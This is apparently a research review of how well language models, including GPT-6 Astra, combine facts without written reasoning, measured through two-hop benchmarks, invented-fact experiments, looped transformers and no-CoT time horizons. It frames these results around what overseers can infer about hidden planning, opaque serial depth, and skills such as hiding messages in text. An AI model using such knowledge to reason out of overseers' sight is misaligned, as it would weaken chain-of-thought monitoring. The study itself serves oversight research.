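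The models of late 2025 probably passed the specific test Gao set but fell short of the general ability it was meant to represent. This depends a little on how simple the facts are. Greenblatt's sums include some facts more obscure than Euler's age, such as the number of Schubert's surviving string quartets. But obscure facts can't account for much of the shortfall, because the scores were about the same on sums of one atomic number and one age at death, where Opus 4.5 got 85.1% and Gemini got 91.5%.

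Gao does not appear to have resolved either market. On December 16, 2025, traders put the chance of a yes on the uranium question at 90%. In September 2026, Subramani found one of Gao's markets still open at 68%, more than eight months after it was due to close. Subramani guessed that Gao hadn't had time or that the result was hard to verify, and couldn't remember any compelling evidence that a model before GPT-6 Astra could meet the market's condition. If that market was the one about uranium, Opus 4.5's results are such evidence.

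### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on new questions

GPT-6 Astra had done far better than earlier models on existing problems without written reasoning, and Subramani thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI had trained it on those problems. To check, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran them on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. The instructions were not to reason and to "emit the final answer on your very first token".

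One series of four questions shows most clearly where the two models reach their limits. The longest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in a certain inventor's surname. Getting there takes six steps:

1. Recall that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. Recall that the longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. Work out that Belgrade is the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube.
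4. Recall the inventor after whom Belgrade's international airport is named.
5. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
6. Name the element with that atomic number.

Each shorter question starts one step further along the chain, from Ulm, the Danube or Belgrade. Subramani kept the answers out of the main post so that future models would not learn them from it.

| Question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
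|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra scored 100% on the shortest question, which starts from Belgrade, so it can recall whose name is on the airport, count the letters and name the element within one answer. Its failures on the three longer questions must therefore come from the earlier steps or from the length of the chain. Sol scored only 30% on the shortest question, so its near-zero scores on the longer ones add little evidence about the effect of the extra steps.

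Starting from the Danube instead of Ulm raised Astra's score by eight points, which is less than one standard error, so the step from Ulm to the river may not lower the score. The step from the Danube to Belgrade clearly does lower it. That step also takes more than a single recall, because the model has to put Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade in order along the river unless it has learned which comes last.

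The result for Einstein's birthplace is unusual. Asking for it cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%, a drop of almost four standard errors. If each step failed independently, Astra would have to fail to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm about two times in three, which is implausible for such a well-known fact. A better explanation is that the model is running out of layers, because even an easy extra step delays every step after it. That would fit with the late first hops that Biran and colleagues found in Llama models. Alternatively, Einstein's name may distract the model, for instance by causing it to count the letters in "Einstein". Checking which wrong elements Astra named would help to decide between these explanations.

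Another pair of questions shows no effect of length. The shorter one asks for the surname of a very famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake. The longer one replaces sake with the national alcoholic drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra answered both correctly every time, while Sol never got the shorter one right and got the longer one right once in 20 attempts. The longer version nominally adds two steps, but a model that recognises Japan's flag and reads that the question is about a grain can probably guess the grain without identifying the drink.

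Both models failed completely on a prompt asking them to decode an enciphered sentence from one solved example. Overall, Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and that Sol's was more like two or three. Subramani suspects that the difference comes from Astra's reported looped design, which runs some of the model's layers more than once.

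### How much 24 prompts can establish

There is strong evidence that Astra is better than Sol at this kind of question. Both models received the same questions and instructions, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, since hardly anyone would have had a reason to connect Einstein's birthplace with the length of an inventor's surname. Subramani no longer strongly suspected contamination after seeing the results.

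Hidden reasoning would be a more serious worry, because it may not be possible to turn Astra's reasoning off. The software developer Simon Willison tried Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and reported that it doesn't support "none". ARC Prize's list of results does include Astra at "none", perhaps because ARC Prize had a different kind of access. Subramani's test therefore relies on the instructions and on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which was zero on every sample. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also recorded zero reasoning tokens on all of about 71,000 samples with a similar instruction, which is some reassurance. Astra's failures on the longest airport question are also reassuring.

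The size of Astra's lead is much less certain. Subramani calls the study unsystematic and published only seven of the 24 prompts in full, chosen as the most instructive. Sol did badly on all seven, so they exaggerate the typical difference between the models. They also cover only three separate problems, since four prompts lead to the same airport, two lead to the same physicist, and the last is the cipher. Running each prompt 20 or 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but not how it would do on another question of the same length, just as 128 correct sums didn't show how Opus 4.5 would do on other pairs of facts.

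The airport questions are easier to guess than they look. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven elements to choose from. Guessing evenly among them would be right about 14% of the time, and Astra's score on the longest question, four out of 20 (20%), can't be distinguished from that. On Greenblatt's questions, always giving the same answer would be right less than 5% of the time. A model might also favour one guess, and since all four questions have the same answer, favouring the right one would raise its score on all of them. Sol evidently didn't guess evenly, because it got none of the 50 Danube questions right, when guessing evenly would have got about seven.

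Astra may also have used a shortcut. Few international airports are named after an inventor, so a model might get the right inventor from the words "airport" and "inventor" without identifying the city. Astra can't have relied on this consistently, or the longer questions would have been as easy as the short one, but it may have helped on some of the samples. A tester could measure how much with blanked questions like those Yang and colleagues used, by asking about an inventor whose name is on the airport of "a national capital" and counting how often Astra still gives the right element. Subramani thinks Astra may have skipped steps on some of the questions, but considers it unlikely for most.

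Spelling makes the results harder to interpret too. Language models read tokens, not letters, so counting letters or matching the first three is a separate skill, and both the physicist and airport questions depend on it. Sol may have found the right inventor from Belgrade and miscounted, or recognised the grain and failed to match its spelling to a first name. If so, part of Astra's improvement would be in spelling. Giving both models the inventor's surname and asking how many letters it has would quickly settle this for the airport questions.

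Subramani's prompts also provide little evidence about two-hop questions. The shortest question in the airport series has three steps, and Astra already gets it right every time. A few hundred ordinary two-hop questions would show whether Astra makes two hops almost without error or only on famous facts. It may do so only on famous facts, because a large model is likely to know Belgrade's airport, the spelling of a surname and the first few elements of the periodic table very well.

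Subramani gave the models no filler tokens, so Astra's scores might have been higher with them. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. But on a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered its score by about 14 points.

### Models newer than GPT-6 Astra

No one seems to have published a comparable test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Recent evaluations of these models assess finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared the same two with Gemini 4 Neon on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design,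 law and finance. Neither measures what a model can recall and combine when it has to answer immediately.

GPT-6 Astra is therefore the latest OpenAI model with public results on factual questions answered without written reasoning. For Google and Anthropic, the latest are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from almost a year earlier, in November 2025. Another post may add a little on Astra. A comment under *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* refers to a post about what the model can do without written reasoning, and describes the model's skills as "unusually lopsided", with great strength on some types of task.

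The Anthropic part of this gap will be hard to close because outsiders can't turn off thinking on Fable 5.2. Astra could be tested now, but nobody has done it. Greenblatt's code is public and can generate the main question set and both sets based on Gao's questions. Running them on Astra with an immediate-answer prompt would let us compare its two-hop accuracy with GPT-4's 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's 60%. The element-name questions would be especially informative because the best score so far is 36%, they need no spelling, and a model can't do well on them by recalling facts in parallel.

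## Training experiments with invented facts and repeated layers

Even strict screening can't fully exclude memorised answers to questions about real facts. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on invented facts. No document links an invented husband to his wife's birthplace, so a model that reliably names the birthplace must have combined two facts.

Training experiments also let researchers change a model's design while keeping the facts the same. In 2026, several teams used such experiments to compare ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run some of their layers more than once. Their results are relevant to a dispute about whether looping explains GPT-6 Astra's gain.

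### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of three entities, each linked by two facts. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

They taught these facts to four existing models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The training text gave every single-hop fact in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains it also included the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once immediately, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243 chains, which were used as the test, the models saw only the separate facts.

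All four models learned the single-hop facts, and with a chain of thought they answered the two-hop questions with high accuracy. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

A model might have some ability to join facts and still get every question wrong, if the right answer always came second. Balesni and colleagues therefore also compared probabilities. If $a$ is the right answer to question $q$, and $a'$ is the answer to another question chosen at random, then even a weak ability to join the facts should make the average of

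$$\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a' \mid q)$$

greater than zero. It didn't. After all that training, the models considered Showing no more likely than some other person's birthplace. GPT-4o failed just as Llama 3 8B did, although it is a much stronger model.

The team then tried two ways of helping the 8B Llama. One was to make it store first-hop facts in lower layers and second-hop facts in higher ones, which should have worked if the only problem was that the second fact sat in too early a layer. The model still couldn't combine the facts.

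The other attempt rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity. Training normally minimises a single quantity, the error in predicting text ($\mathcal{L}_{LM}$). The team added a penalty ($\mathcal{L}_{aux}$) for hidden states that did not reveal the bridge entity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. One version checked whether "Hay" could be read from the hidden state as if it were the next token. Another checked whether the hidden state resembled the embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the bottom layer. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, so the model had learned those particular bridge entities and not how to find one. Two-hop accuracy did not improve.

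### Conditions under which models joined new facts

The 8B Llama did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts, even when they were mixed in with facts from ten other chains. This is a weaker version of what Claude Opus 4.5 did with Greenblatt's look-up tables.

The model also did better than chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. This probably doesn't count as joining facts, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can link them directly. When a reader raised this objection, Balesni and colleagues agreed that success in this case probably isn't true reasoning.

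They had also tried documents that placed facts from other chains between the two relevant ones. With three other chains in the document, accuracy averaged about 5%. With ten, it fell to chance, although the right answer remained slightly more probable than a random one. The same reader repeated the three-chain version and got about 25% on one run, which the reader took as a sign that the model was really joining the two facts. But a document with four chains mentions four birthplaces, so a model could also score 25% by remembering only which document Russ appeared in and picking one of its birthplaces. The reader later suggested that a better test would be whether the model picks the right birthplace more often than the wrong ones from the same document.

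The most informative version combined an invented fact with one the model had learned in its original training. For example, the team taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model could not have memorised the answer. The team built 17 such sets, each with about 20 invented facts, on subjects such as countries of birth and programming languages.

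The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. If it could combine only facts that it also recalled separately, it combined about 31% (0.20/0.65) of the pairs it knew. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since some questions, such as those about the type of programming language, have few possible answers. But the model also gave the right answers clearly higher probability than random ones, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

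Llama 3 of the same size answered 59% of Liu and colleagues' two-hop questions when it knew both facts, but those facts were both natural and shortcuts were possible. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but shortcuts probably explain at least some of the gap.

### What GPT-4o's failure implies

In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues called the failure "The Two-Hop Curse", and they later wrote that they had expected something like the reversal curse. The experiment with Nadia made the name hard to defend, because a curse would apply to any two facts learned separately, and Llama 3 8B sometimes joined such facts when one was real rather than invented. The revised title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, emphasizes method. Balesni and colleagues warn of false successes, in which a model seems to join real facts but has used a shortcut,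 and of false failures, in which a model fails an artificial experiment despite having the ability in ordinary use.

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, could state the invented facts separately but failed to combine them. Testing that a model knows both single-hop facts therefore doesn't show that it knows them in a form it can combine. The failure doesn't extend to all of GPT-4o's two-hop reasoning, since the same model combined about half of the pairs it knew in Khandelwal and Pavlick's test. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* also found moderate accuracy on natural facts in later models.

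An experiment by a reader of Balesni and colleagues' post gives some informal support to the idea that a bridge entity must appear in many training facts before a model can use it. The reader trained a small Pythia model on a matching game with six kinds of item. After training on 12 of the 30 possible links, the model filled in links that were not in its training data.

An overseer also can't infer from this result how much a model can plan without writing. The facts most relevant to misbehaviour, such as how a test is scored, may well be in the prompt, where the model can combine them much more easily.

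### Why knowing a fact isn't the same as being able to use it

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes a more specific explanation, based on a small transformer trained from scratch on an artificial world. The world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all meaningless symbols. Each entity has 20 facts, for a total of 40,000.

The researchers trained the model on all 40,000 facts individually, and on 273,600 two-hop questions built only from 95% of those facts. These facts are called "practised" here because the model was trained on questions that combined them. The remaining 2,000 "unpractised" facts appeared in training only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions that used each combination of practised and unpractised facts.

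| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, 8 layers | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | near 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model could recall each fact individually, but even after 3.5 million training steps, it could use an unpractised fact only for the first hop, not the second.

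To find out why, the researchers looked at what each layer does. On a two-hop question, the model identifies the bridge entity by about layer 5, and layers 6 to 8 look up the second fact. On a single-hop question, the lower layers look up the fact, and layers 6 to 8 only convert the result into an output. Training on two-hop questions teaches the upper layers to look up the facts used in those questions, but training on a fact on its own doesn't. A fact learned only on its own is therefore available only to the lower layers, which have already finished by the time the model needs it for the second hop.

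Two checks support this account. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading the earlier part of the question, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-hop questions but barely changed on single-hop ones. They also trained the upper layers further on the 2,000 unpractised facts, using the model's own internal representations as input. This training included no two-hop questions, yet it substantially improved the two failing cases.

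*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reached a similar conclusion by measuring how many facts models of different sizes could store. A model seems to need to learn each fact twice, once for each hop, to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, but only once if it can use one. One of the researchers, replying to Balesni and colleagues, added that a model had to practise the first fact too. That doesn't fit the score of over 80% in the table, possibly because the training sets differed.

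The table fits the results on invented facts well. When both facts were invented and the test chains had no practice questions, the models failed, as in the bottom row. When the first fact was invented and the second was natural, Llama 3 8B sometimes succeeded, as in the second row, perhaps because its original training had given it practice with facts about Scala. If this is right, models should usually fail when the first fact is natural and the second is invented. Balesni and colleagues did not test this, but they pointed to such an experiment by Jiahai Feng.

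The same account would explain why forcing the facts into the right layers didn't help. The upper layers may have held the fact that Hay was born in Showing, but they had learned to find it from the word "Hay" in the text, and the first hop doesn't add that word to the text.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its hidden states back through layers they have already passed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs all of them twice for each token, which takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but needs memory for only 22.

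On the second pass, a looped model can retrieve facts stored in layers before the one where it completed the first hop. In the "Imagine" example, an ordinary model fails if it stores the song's performer in layer 20 and Lennon's marriage in layer 10. A looped model identifies Lennon at layer 20 on the first pass and retrieves his marriage at layer 10 on the second. It also needs only one copy of each fact, because the same layers handle both hops.

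The looped model in the table runs its four distinct layers twice, so its computation is as deep as the ordinary eight-layer model's, but it has half as many layers to store facts in. It still joined most of the pairs that the ordinary model couldn't, after about a third as many training steps.

The looped model's exact scores are less certain, because *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports two sets. The main results give 97% on questions with an unpractised first fact and 84% when both facts were unpractised, but an appendix gives about 80% and 60%. The two sets may come from models of different sizes, since models with more layers did better on the hardest questions. Even the lower scores are far above the ordinary model's near-zero score when neither fact was practised.

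On questions written in ordinary language from Wikidata facts, a looped model of the same type scored 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. A version based on the Llama design scored 74% and 62%. These models are all small and trained on many two-hop questions, which a commercial model may not do.

Looping also forces the model to represent an entity in one consistent form, because the same bottom layers must process Lennon as a word on the first pass and as a hidden state on the second. The researchers measured how closely the bridge entity's hidden state in layer 5 matched its state in layer 1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The ordinary model scored about 0 and the looped model 0.81.

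Even when the correct bridge entity can be read almost perfectly from a looped model's hidden state after the first pass, that state can still be too different from the entity's embedding for the second pass to use. In small models, correcting the hidden state without further training nearly closes the remaining gap.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, also used looped transformers to address the failure to combine stored facts. One challenge they set was systematic generalisation, the ability to combine knowledge in ways that training did not cover.

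A simple calculation shows why even one extra pass could help with longer chains. Suppose each fact sits in a single layer, chosen at random, and a model can use a fact the moment it reaches that layer. An ordinary model can answer only if all the facts lie in the right order from bottom to top. Each time the next fact lies below the last one, the model needs another pass. For a question with $h$ hops, let $A(h,k)$ be the number of possible orders with $k$ such backward steps. The share of questions that a model can answer in $p$ passes is then

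$$\frac{1}{h!}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} A(h,k).$$

| Hops | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% | 78% |

The model answers half the two-hop questions with one pass and half the four-hop questions with two. These figures aren't predictions for real models, which may store a fact in several places and need several layers for each look-up. Reordering the facts also failed in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, so order isn't the only obstacle. But the table shows that a second pass can have a much larger effect on chains of facts than on tasks where the order of layers doesn't matter.

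### What explains GPT-6 Astra's gain?

About two days before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

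Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This makes it unlikely that Astra runs its layers dozens of times. It doesn't confirm that Astra loops its layers at all, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement, as Raschka points out.

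The statement also does not rule out looping as the cause of Astra's gain. The four-layer looped model beat an ordinary model of the same depth, so performance depends partly on which facts each layer can reach. The statement also compares Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra outperformed on Subramani's questions. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

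Even a twofold increase in depth might have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites tests of open models in which 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon, the time people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. If that relationship held, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six:

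$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2.$$

According to the post, the tests had several weaknesses, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The figure is therefore best taken as a reason not to assume that "within a factor of two" means "about the same".

It is also unclear how OpenAI counts depth. In an ordinary transformer, a later layer's results can reach an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes. In some looped designs, the first pass on a token can read what later passes stored for earlier tokens. The longest chain of computation then grows with the length of the text, even if the model makes few passes per token. Nothing public shows whether Astra works this way.

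Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent, not to looping or to any training that discouraged written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the range of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number. It adds that OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer customers a setting to turn off reasoning.

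The card's only remark about causes in this area is about Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, such as its ability to follow an instruction to reason in alternating capitals. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not particularly contribute to this control. OpenAI also reports that the control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, and that it is correlated with the gain in answering without reasoning. This hints that training contributed to both, but it doesn't rule out that looping helped Astra join facts.

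Subramani argues that something specific must let the model retrieve more facts and work on them in sequence. Calling it "more intelligent" doesn't really explain this, since a model could be more intelligent by reasoning better in writing. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, and lets a hidden state carry back far more information than a single written token could. If so, looping could help greatly even if total depth hardly changed, which is what the experiments with small models found.

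Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but that looping is a minor contributor and better training methods and data contribute most. In an earlier note, Raschka had argued that using a larger model would have the same effect as extra passes, because both add computation before each token. *SMELT*, a study Raschka describes, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters and computation per token. It estimated that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text by roughly 7% to 18%.

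That supports Raschka's view that looping is a modest improvement overall, but it is weaker evidence about two-hop questions. Very little text requires a model to join two facts immediately, so even a large improvement in that ability could barely affect the average. In another study in Raschka's survey, looping hardly changed the number of facts a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. That is roughly what one would expect if looping helps a model use facts it already has.

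The strongest argument for OpenAI's account is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4 on Greenblatt's two-hop questions and, as far as is publicly known, isn't looped. Large gains evidently don't require looping. But when Balesni and colleagues tested models on invented facts, the more capable GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B. Looping could plausibly explain a good part of Astra's lead over Sol, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much.

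### Evidence that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could learn most by comparing a looped model with an ordinary model of the same depth, trained on the same data. If the looped model combined many more pairs of facts, Subramani would be right about the mechanism, regardless of how the two models scored on other tests. Testing Astra with fewer or more passes would also help, if its design allows that. But a drop in accuracy with fewer passes wouldn't be conclusive, because removing a pass also reduces the total computation, and a model can do badly because it wasn't trained with that number of passes.

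Testing versions of Astra saved at different points in its training would address the other explanation in the dispute, that training improved its two-hop accuracy. Astra's design stays the same throughout training, so any large rise in accuracy during reinforcement learning would have to come from the training.

Companies could also narrow the possibilities by reporting their models' opaque serial depth. Google DeepMind researchers define this as the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* follows that definition and sets out a way to measure the depth. Figures for Astra and Sol would replace the comparison with GPT-4 and would cover designs in which depth grows with the length of the text, but they wouldn't show whether Astra uses its depth to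 revisit stored facts.

Outsiders could repeat the invented-fact experiment on Astra if OpenAI let them train it. Questions that combine two invented facts make a good test because the stronger ordinary model did no better on them than the weaker one. A high score would favour the explanation that Astra repeats its layers, while a score at chance would suggest that whatever improved its answers on natural facts doesn't help with facts learned late in training.

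An open model would be a simpler place to start. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times, and Raschka notes that its public code computes every pass before choosing which one supplies the answer. A tester could therefore measure the model's accuracy on two-hop questions after each pass. If that accuracy jumped between the first and second passes while accuracy on the single-hop facts behind those questions stayed level, that would be good evidence that the extra pass helps a model join facts. This would test the proposed mechanism in a language model trained on ordinary text, though it wouldn't settle how much looping helped Astra.

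## How much other abilities grew over the same years

On Greenblatt's questions, two-hop accuracy rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Models improved at almost everything in those years, so the rise could be part of general progress. If so, two-hop accuracy should follow broader measures of ability fairly closely.

### Two-hop accuracy and a general index

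The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the broadest measure available, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses it to compare models over periods too long for any single benchmark, because the best models eventually answer nearly every question on a given test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The table sets two-hop accuracy beside index scores that Epoch AI calculated from data of September 1, 2026.

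| Model | Index score | 90% interval | Two-hop accuracy, main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 140.9 to 144.5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 | below 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 60% |

The two measures rise together if Opus 4.5 is excluded. Opus 4.5 scores seven points above Opus 4 on the index, and their intervals don't overlap, but it did worse on two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro scores only three points above Opus 4.5, which is within the margin of error, but its two-hop accuracy is at least about twice as high.

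A simple calculation shows how far Opus 4.5 is from the pattern. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as the index rises. If $p$ is two-hop accuracy, such a curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{ECI}.$$

The curve that passes through GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro predicts 36% for Opus 4, fairly close to its actual 31%. It predicts 53% for Opus 4.5, which is more than 20 points too high. Four models are too few to establish the shape of the true curve, but an error that large suggests general ability poorly predicts how well a particular model joins facts.

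Llama 2 shows a similar split. The index rises from 98 for the 7B model to 114 for the 70B model. Yang and colleagues found that the first hop improved over the same range of sizes but the second did not.

The index also reflects written reasoning, which a two-hop test deliberately excludes. Its scores for newer models usually come from runs with reasoning switched on. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, for example, lists Opus 4.5 with "32k thinking", an allowance of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning. GPT-4 had no reasoning stage. Among models without one, the best index score rose by only about six points a year, from 126 for GPT-4 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Written reasoning therefore probably accounts for some of the 27-point gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

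### How to fit a time horizon

Tests that require an immediate answer on many kinds of task give a closer comparison. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere ran such tests for their 2026 paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The tasks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

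Ward and colleagues calculate each model's no-CoT time horizon as follows:

1. Estimate how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, paper and a pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks come with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from examples.
2. Run the model on every question, using prompts and limits on the answer format that leave no room for reasoning.
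3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the horizon.

If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. This is an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of time. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of three minutes and $b = 0.5$, a model would complete 76% of 18-second tasks and 24% of half-hour tasks.

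To measure the uncertainty, the team repeated the fit 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs, and allowing for errors in the human times.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

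Human time is a loose measure of how much reasoning a question needs, so the team also measured reasoning in tokens. They gave each question to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and horizons doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). This trend is similar to the one based on human time, which is some evidence that the growth doesn't depend on the estimated human times.

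A forerunner of the study, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), covered only mathematics. It estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling every nine months. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical entrant in a US school competition, and thought the answers seemed roughly reasonable. The figure for Opus 4.5 is slightly above the one for GPT-5.5, a later model with a higher index score, probably because the tasks differed. Horizons from different suites therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

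### Comparison with tasks that allow reasoning

The evaluation group METR introduced the time horizon to measure models that are allowed to reason in writing. METR found that the horizon on multi-step software tasks doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the trend without written reasoning.

Just over three years separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 182 days grows about 75-fold, while one that doubles every 373 days grows about eightfold.

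Ward and colleagues report that the two trends diverged after GPT-4. They attribute most of the improvement since then to reasoning in text, and much less to what a model can do in a single forward pass. The index data support this, since the index began growing faster around the time companies started releasing reasoning models.

But the evidence for a difference in speed is weaker than it looks from the two headline numbers. The 95% interval for the trend without reasoning starts at 167 days, so it includes 182. METR's tasks were also all software projects, while Ward and colleagues' ranged from arithmetic to monitoring for sabotage. Still, when Ward and colleagues calculated separate trends by subject, the doubling times ran from 246 to 387 days, all longer than METR's. The explanation is plausible, but a much better test would be to run the same models on the same tasks with and without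 reasoning.

An eightfold increase since GPT-4 is still substantial. Models improved over the same period at many tasks they had to do without writing anything down, so the rise in two-hop accuracy doesn't by itself show that joining facts improved unusually fast.

### GPT-6 Astra's horizon

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for Astra on 37 of the 43 benchmarks. Thirty-one of these have short answers, and six have longer ones, such as computer programs. The estimated horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based on mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

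If the earlier trend had continued, a model released in early September would have had a horizon of about four minutes. Even the low end of Astra's range is longer than the horizon projected from that trend for 2028.

The range is so wide because Astra scores near 100% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has few tasks that take people many hours. The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis deals with this:

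| Data used for the fit | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer benchmarks as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| The same, without those where Astra's scores hardly vary | 9.2 minutes |
| The 31, plus ten hypothetical benchmarks on which Astra scores 0% | 18.7 minutes |
| All 37, plus the ten hypothetical benchmarks | 25.4 minutes |

The 2.5-hour figure comes from a very flat curve, with $b$ at about 0.28, so making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success only by about half. A small change in the scores therefore moves the 50% point a long way, and the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the suite.

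To make the curve steeper, the analysis added ten hypothetical benchmarks to the suite, with tasks that take people between two and 96 hours, and counted Astra as failing every question on them. Ten was a rule of thumb, chosen to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had nearly completed. With different numbers of hypothetical benchmarks and different task lengths, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

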